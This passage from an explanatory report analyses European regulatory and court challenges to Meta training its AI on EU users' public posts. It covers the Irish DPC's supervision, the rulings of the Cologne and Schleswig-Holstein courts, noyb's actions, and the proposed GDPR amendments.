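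Between 2021 and 2025, the DPC dealt in this way with about 180 AI products and services from companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, according to its own summary (Data Protection Commission, 2026). They included language models, facial recognition and tools for estimating a user's age. Most of these engagements ended in recommendations. In its *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025), the DPC counted 97 recommendations for improvements before companies began using the data. The Global Privacy Assembly, the forum of regulators that gives the awards, shortlisted the DPC in its enforcement category that year.

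The DPC argues that a regulator can protect people best before a product reaches the market. This is a strong argument for AI training, because a later fine does not remove a post that a filter could have kept out of the model. Supervision is also quick by the standards of European data protection. About three months passed between Meta's revised documents and the DPC's statement, while noyb had put the average age of its cases at the DPC at more than 16 months. The DPC can also act when a company refuses to cooperate, as it did with X.

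The drawback of supervision is that it produces no reasoned decision that anyone can appeal. Article 78 of the GDPR lets people challenge a regulator's legally binding decisions in court, but a recommendation is not binding, and a statement that neither approves nor prohibits anything gives a court little to review. Other European regulators also lose the formal say that a proposed decision would give them. In Meta's case they gave feedback, but the public does not know what they wrote or how much of it the DPC adopted. A user who disagrees with the result of the balancing test cannot see how the DPC carried it out, or even whether the DPC reached a conclusion.

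Complaints partly get around this, because they have to end in some kind of outcome. The March 2026 decision on noyb's Irish complaint was one such outcome, but it answered a challenge to the 2024 plan. A formal inquiry into the training Meta actually carried out would fill the gap, and the DPC could have opened one without giving up its early talks with companies. It has done both with X, which is on its list of supervised companies.

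Recommendations are easy to mistake for decisions. Woollacott reported that 72% of the "decisions" from the DPC's supervision staff involved transparency, but the figures in the DPC's own report are for issues cited in recommendations.

### Private messages and AI agents

On 4 December 2026, the DPC took a much firmer position on private communications, writing that training AI on them is a serious intrusion and "is not compliant with the GDPR". Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) concerns agents, AI programs that carry out tasks for a person and may need access to that person's email or messages. Several companies had planned to train their models on what such tools extracted from private messages, but committed not to after talks with the DPC.

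The DPC reached that conclusion publicly, within a few weeks and without announcing a formal inquiry. It is evidently willing to state a legal view this way when it has one, which makes its silence on the legality of training on public posts more noticeable. It was less definite about special category data, saying that companies may not train on it "unless in full compliance with the GDPR". That adds nothing to the law, but several companies promised not to use such data, and talks with them were continuing.

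Part of the DPC's reasoning would also apply to the friend in the Cork photos. The DPC was concerned that people who write to someone with an AI agent probably don't know the agent can read their messages. Much as with the friend, another person's choice exposes their data and nobody tells them.

The DPC did not name the companies, as Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* noted, so it is unclear whether Meta was among them. Meta had excluded private messages from its training from the start, but by September 2025 it made an exception for messages that someone in the chat chose to share with its AI. If Meta gave the DPC the same commitment as the other companies, that exception may no longer apply.

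## Challenges in German courts and from campaigners and other authorities

### noyb's threat to sue

On 14 May 2025, a week before the DPC published its statement, noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter, a formal offer to settle before a lawsuit. noyb wanted Meta to ask users for consent. It said that if Meta refused, it might seek an injunction (a court order to stop the training) and later bring a class action for damages. An EU directive on collective redress lets approved groups like noyb bring such cases in various member states, not only Ireland.

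noyb argued that an injunction would force Meta to delete any illegally trained model, including the non-European data mixed into it. That is less certain than noyb made it sound. The EDPB had told regulators that deleting a model must be proportionate, and a court might well apply a similar limit. The damages figure was an illustration. At €500 for each of about 400 million users, noyb arrived at €200 billion.

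In its letter, noyb argued that Meta did not need to train on every user's posts because it would have enough data to learn European languages if 10% of users consented. noyb gave no evidence for the 10% figure, and users who consent may not write like other users.

Meta replied that it was "fully compliant with EU data protection rules", according to Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025). noyb appears not to have sued. It was still assessing a class action in August 2025, and its *Annual Report 2025 out now!*, published in October 2026, mentions the letter but no lawsuit. noyb was preparing its first collective redress case against CRIF, an Austrian credit agency.

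The Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet), which had joined noyb's Norwegian complaint in 2024, also wrote to Meta on 22 May. It added a consumer law argument that Meta's notices might mislead people (Norwegian Consumer Council, 2025). WhatsApp users had read in a notice that Meta would not train its AI on their conversations with Meta AI, but the terms linked below the notice allowed it to.

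### What users knew and wanted

In August, noyb (2025) published a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, which it had commissioned from the Gallup Institute. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training, and 27% had never heard of the plan. About 40% of Instagram users remembered the in-app notification, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among people aged 16 to 30, 21% remembered hearing from Meta, compared with 48% of those over 60.

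The 7% figure measures what people want, but the balancing test concerns what they could reasonably expect. The figures on awareness are more relevant, and they support both sides. Most users knew about the plan, but many had evidently heard of it from someone other than Meta, and knowing about it in 2025 does not show what they expected when they posted something in 2012. noyb also went beyond the survey results when it estimated that 68.5 million people in the EU had never heard of the plan. It applied a German survey to the whole EU, and 27% of the EU's 274 million users would be 74 million.

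Meta replied that it had again notified all Facebook and Instagram users in the EU that year, David Meyer reported in The Register.

### The Cologne court on legitimate interests

On 12 May, the consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Cologne Higher Regional Court for an injunction. The court held a hearing on 22 May and rejected the application the next day, four days before the training began (case 15 UKl 2/25).

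This was a summary ruling, in which judges decide quickly on limited evidence. Meta had to justify its data use, but only had to show that its factual claims were more likely true than not. The consumer organisation's application covered only what people had published, so the court did not rule on conversations with Meta AI.

The court readily accepted Meta's interest as legitimate. Commercial interests can be legitimate, and Meta had described a specific product, an assistant adapted to regional customs that could answer questions in chats, help plan a holiday or draft a text. This description was much more precise than the "artificial intelligence technology" of the 2024 privacy policy. The interest was also present and not speculative, because Meta wanted to start training immediately.

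The consumer organisation argued that the processing was not necessary because Meta had less intrusive options. It could use anonymised or synthetic (artificially generated) data, or only people's conversations with its AI. The organisation also argued that Meta had to show a need for every item of data. The court replied that because the EDPB had accepted that legitimate interests could justify AI training, the law must not set conditions nobody can meet. It saw no sufficiently reliable alternative. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, Meta had credibly shown that it had examined synthetic data and found it less suitable. Thomas Fuchs, the Hamburg commissioner, told the court that he too accepted the necessity in principle, but had doubts about details such as credit card numbers and number plates.

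The court answered those doubts by pointing to Meta's de-identification, which the ruling covers in more detail than the DPC's statement does. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the measures covered full names, email addresses, phone numbers, bank details, number plates and postal addresses, among other things, but Meta did not obscure faces in photos. The friend's face in the Cork photos would therefore remain visible.

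The balancing test was harder for Meta. The court found that users could expect AI training only on what they had posted since 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had announced that month. Before that, many people did not know what AI training was, and this use of their posts went far beyond ordinary product improvement. AI companies' common practice of scraping the web did not change what users could expect. Fuchs would have set the date later, at about 27 May 2025.

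On this reasoning, the woman in Cork could not have expected Meta to train AI on her joke from 2012, but she would still lose. The court held that users could protect themselves by objecting or by making their posts private, that six weeks was long enough to decide, and that the objection form worked, apart from a normal rate of errors. The posts were already public and search engines could find them, so the court expected little additional harm. It considered only the training and left possible later harms, such as disinformation, to separate cases.

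The court acknowledged that her brother could not protect himself in this way, and that nobody could object on behalf of institutional accounts, such as those of schools and kindergartens, which may contain pictures of children. It still considered the intrusion fairly minor, because a model is unlikely to reproduce in an answer a detail that appears only once in a huge dataset. Meta had also said at the hearing that it would leave such data out of future training if someone asked for its deletion, so the data would gradually fade.

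The court gave Meta's interest extra weight because the EU's AI Act aims to make Europe a world leader in safe, trustworthy and ethical AI. This argument is weak because that aim does not establish whether a particular use of data is trustworthy. The EDPB had not assessed Meta's plan, although the court described the safeguards as ones the EDPB had worked out over several months, partly with Meta's project in mind.

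### Sensitive posts about other people

The court was sure that the training data would include special category data, and it accepted that even one such item could trigger the prohibition on processing it. It applied the exception for data people had "manifestly made public" to what they had posted about their own health or politics. The exception could not cover what they had posted about someone else's health, such as a brother's chemotherapy.

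The court avoided the prohibition on sensitive data in another way, by relying on a 2019 Court of Justice ruling (C-136/17) that it applies to a search engine only once the person concerned has asked for a link to be removed. The Cologne judges applied this to AI training where the company is not deliberately looking for sensitive data, so the brother would have to "activate" the prohibition by asking for his data to be taken out of the post or the training set. They reasoned that otherwise nobody could train generative AI on mass data in the EU, and that lawmakers would have said so in the AI Act if they had intended that.

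The comparison with search engines is obviously incomplete, because the brother can search for his own name and find an unwelcome link but cannot see what is in a training set. By the time he learns of the post, it may be too late to keep it out of the model. The court was unsure of this point and said that in a full trial it would have to consider referring the question to the Court of Justice.

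### Facebook and Instagram data in one training set

The consumer organisation also relied on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for the largest platforms. Article 5(2)(b) prohibits them from combining personal data from one core service with data from another without the user's consent. Facebook and Instagram are both core services, and Meta planned to put posts from both into one training set.

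The court decided that this was not "combining", which it took to mean deliberately linking data about the same person, as Meta might do to build an advertising profile. Meta was instead putting partly de-identified fragments into an unstructured mass. The court found support in the consent rule, which presupposes that an individual user agrees to the combination of their own data.

It admitted that some German scholars read the provision more broadly. The DMA is partly meant to stop large platforms from gaining an advantage by pooling data that smaller competitors cannot get, and a training set drawn from two social networks gives Meta that advantage. The wording fits either reading, so the law's purpose should arguably have counted for more.

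The consumer organisation did not raise Article 5(2)(c), which prohibits using data from a core service in another service the company provides separately. In *Use of personal data for AI Training does not violate DMA*, PwC Legal lawyers Wojtas and Mecklenburg identified this as a possible dispute for a full trial. Meta maintains that its AI is a function integrated into its platforms, not a separate service.

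### Criticism and defence of the ruling

Pesch has criticised the ruling in the most detail. She relied partly on two people who attended the hearing, one involved on the plaintiff's side and the other an independent observer. The official minutes of the six-hour hearing fill three pages and do not record the discussion.

According to the two sources, half the hearing was about the DMA. Meta cited an unpublished European Commission decision, which it at first refused to share, and then emailed less than two pages of it. The judges had suggested that Meta delay the training for two or three months or start with one platform, but Meta declined. After receiving the excerpt, they said that the plan would clearly violate the ban on combining data. The next day they ruled that it would not. Judges may change their minds after a hearing, as Pesch acknowledged, but they did not explain the change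 in their ruling.

Pesch also objected to the evidence. The court described written statements by a Meta product director as affirmations in lieu of an oath, which carry criminal penalties in Germany if they are false. According to her sources, one had only an informal electronic signature and another was a copy, so neither met the formal requirements. The court could have considered them as informal statements, but would then have had to explain why it trusted them. Pesch stressed that she had no evidence that the statements were false.

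Her most important criticism here concerns how the court used the DPC's statement. The DPC published the one-page statement the night before the hearing and cited no provision of the GDPR in it. Her sources said the judges remarked that they would probably have to agree with it. The statement has a smaller role in the written ruling. Near the end of its balancing test, the court mentions that its view matches that of the DPC, which had "so far" not prohibited the training and wanted to watch its effects. However, the DPC had not found the training lawful.

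In its ruling, the court distinguished between improving an existing service and developing independent models that anyone can use, and it put Meta's plan in the second group. Although the ruling never names Llama, Pesch therefore goes too far when she writes that the court seemed unaware that Meta was building a general-purpose model.

She also reported, from the same two sources, that the DPC planned to open proceedings against Meta in October 2025 at the earliest. The DPC announced no inquiry of this kind in 2025. The sources may have misunderstood a remark about Meta's report on its safeguards, which the ruling also dates to October.

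Several commercial lawyers welcomed the outcome. Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025) called the reasoning convincing and warned that a blanket ban would make AI training in Europe "virtually impossible". Freshfields did not say in the article whether it had acted for Meta. It also claimed that the Commission's decision supported the court by distinguishing user profiles from data used for purposes such as AI training. The court was more careful, noting that the excerpt from the decision referred to data of the same person but did not show whether that definition was exhaustive. Pesch, writing after the Commission had published the whole decision, pointed out that the decision concerned personalised advertising.

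Other lawyers were more reserved. Taylor Wessing considered the ruling helpful to companies but not a "free pass". Valentino Halim of the law firm Oppenhoff liked the result but called parts of the reasoning quite surprising, and doubted that the Court of Justice would accept the narrow reading of the ban on sensitive data. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, called the decision "unbelievable".

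The parties cannot appeal against the summary ruling, but the consumer organisation can still take the case to a full trial. Its head, Wolfgang Schuldzinski, said considerable doubts remained about the training's legality, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. It is unclear whether his organisation has taken the case further. A full trial would let the judges hear more evidence, ask the European Commission about the DMA and refer questions to the Court of Justice. Meyer reported that German privacy officials expected the dispute to reach that court.

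### Hamburg's urgency procedure

Fuchs had meanwhile been preparing to stop the training in Germany himself. After the DPC's statement, his authority sent Meta a "hearing letter", according to ICLE's *Meta Is About to Start AI Training on Public EU User Data*. Such a letter gives a company a chance to respond before a regulator acts. Taylor Wessing (2025), citing press reports, wrote that Meta had until 26 May to respond and that Hamburg intended to prohibit training on the data of people in Germany for at least three months. Any ban beyond three months would have required the EDPB's involvement.

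At the Cologne hearing, Fuchs expressed serious concerns about the training and announced the urgency procedure, according to Pesch. He also gave up his view, published in July 2024, that language models do not contain personal data. On 27 May, the day the training began, he dropped the procedure, citing the Cologne ruling and the need for a consistent European position.

The ruling did not oblige him to do so, since it decided only between Meta and the consumer organisation. His reasons are understandable, because a ban in Germany alone would have been hard to defend just after a German court had refused one. But the result was circular. The Cologne court treated the DPC's decision not to intervene as support for its ruling, the Hamburg authority deferred to the court, and the DPC had not decided whether the training was lawful. Only the Cologne court had published legal reasoning on Meta's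 plan, and it had examined the plan in less than two weeks.

### The Schleswig-Holstein case

The next challenge came from SOMI, a Dutch foundation that represents consumers, which applied for an injunction on 27 June, a month after the training began. On 12 August the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) dismissed the application for lack of urgency, so the court did not have to rule on whether the training was legal.

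German courts generally expect an urgent application within about a month of the applicant learning of the problem. The court counted from 14 April, when Meta announced the training. SOMI argued that it had understood the full extent of the plan only after the Cologne hearing, but the court found that Meta's announcement and emails had already covered everything SOMI was challenging. The consumer organisation in the Cologne case, represented by the same law firm as SOMI, had applied by 12 May.

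Pesch found this unconvincing. SOMI was challenging training that was under way, but the court faulted it for not challenging the training before it began, which she considers a different dispute. She also argued that in April Meta's information had been too vague for anyone to judge the plan. The court had reasoned, however, that if SOMI still did not know what Meta was doing, as its lawyers said at the hearing, it could hardly obtain an urgent order against the company.

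The judges nevertheless commented on the law, and they disagreed with the Cologne court. Because Meta had conceded that its model might in rare cases output personal data about private individuals, the judges concluded that such data must be in the model and therefore in the training set. They considered a breach of the rules on special category data highly likely where users had posted about people without accounts, and held that Meta could not justify this by balancing interests. They also rejected the comparison with search engines, because people cannot find out whether their data is in the training set. If the brother in Cork has no account, this reasoning would protect him without his having to request it.

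Fuchs had made the same point about people without accounts at the August hearing, less than three months after dropping his procedure. But the court's remarks did not affect the outcome and are not binding. In the two cases, one German higher court accepted the training after a brief examination, while another saw a probable breach but did not act on it.

### Other authorities

Regulators elsewhere mostly told people how to object. noyb complained that some of them were acting as a "messenger for Meta" and leaving users to protect themselves. *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans' personal data* (2025), a notice on the Icelandic government portal Ísland.is, fits this description. It urged people to object by the end of May and said the data use would otherwise be "deemed approved". That is legally wrong, because silence does not count as approval when a company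 relies on legitimate interests. In Germany, the Hessian data protection commissioner, Alexander Rossnagel, also called on users to opt out as soon as possible.

Malta's regulator, the IDPC, gave similar advice but was more critical. In *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*, published on 22 April 2025, it described the plan as a substantial change of purpose that "may not ordinarily be seen to be compatible" with why people had shared their posts. It questioned whether Meta needed all public content regardless of relevance or sensitivity, and noted that people could not have their data removed from a trained model. These were doubts rather than findings, published a month before the DPC listed Meta's safeguards.

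### The proposal to change the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed settling part of the dispute through legislation. Its Digital Omnibus package would amend the GDPR to state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, subject to the balancing test and an unconditional right to object. It would also add a limited exception for special category data that remains in a training set despite a company's efforts to keep it out.

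The exception would address the problem the two German courts disagreed about. The change on legitimate interests would alter less, because the EDPB already accepts that basis in principle. Freshfields welcomed the package as a step towards legal clarity, while noyb accused the Commission of wanting to wreck core principles of the GDPR. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package's privacy rules, so the final wording may differ considerably from the Commission's. In October 2026 noyb published an analysis of these amendments.
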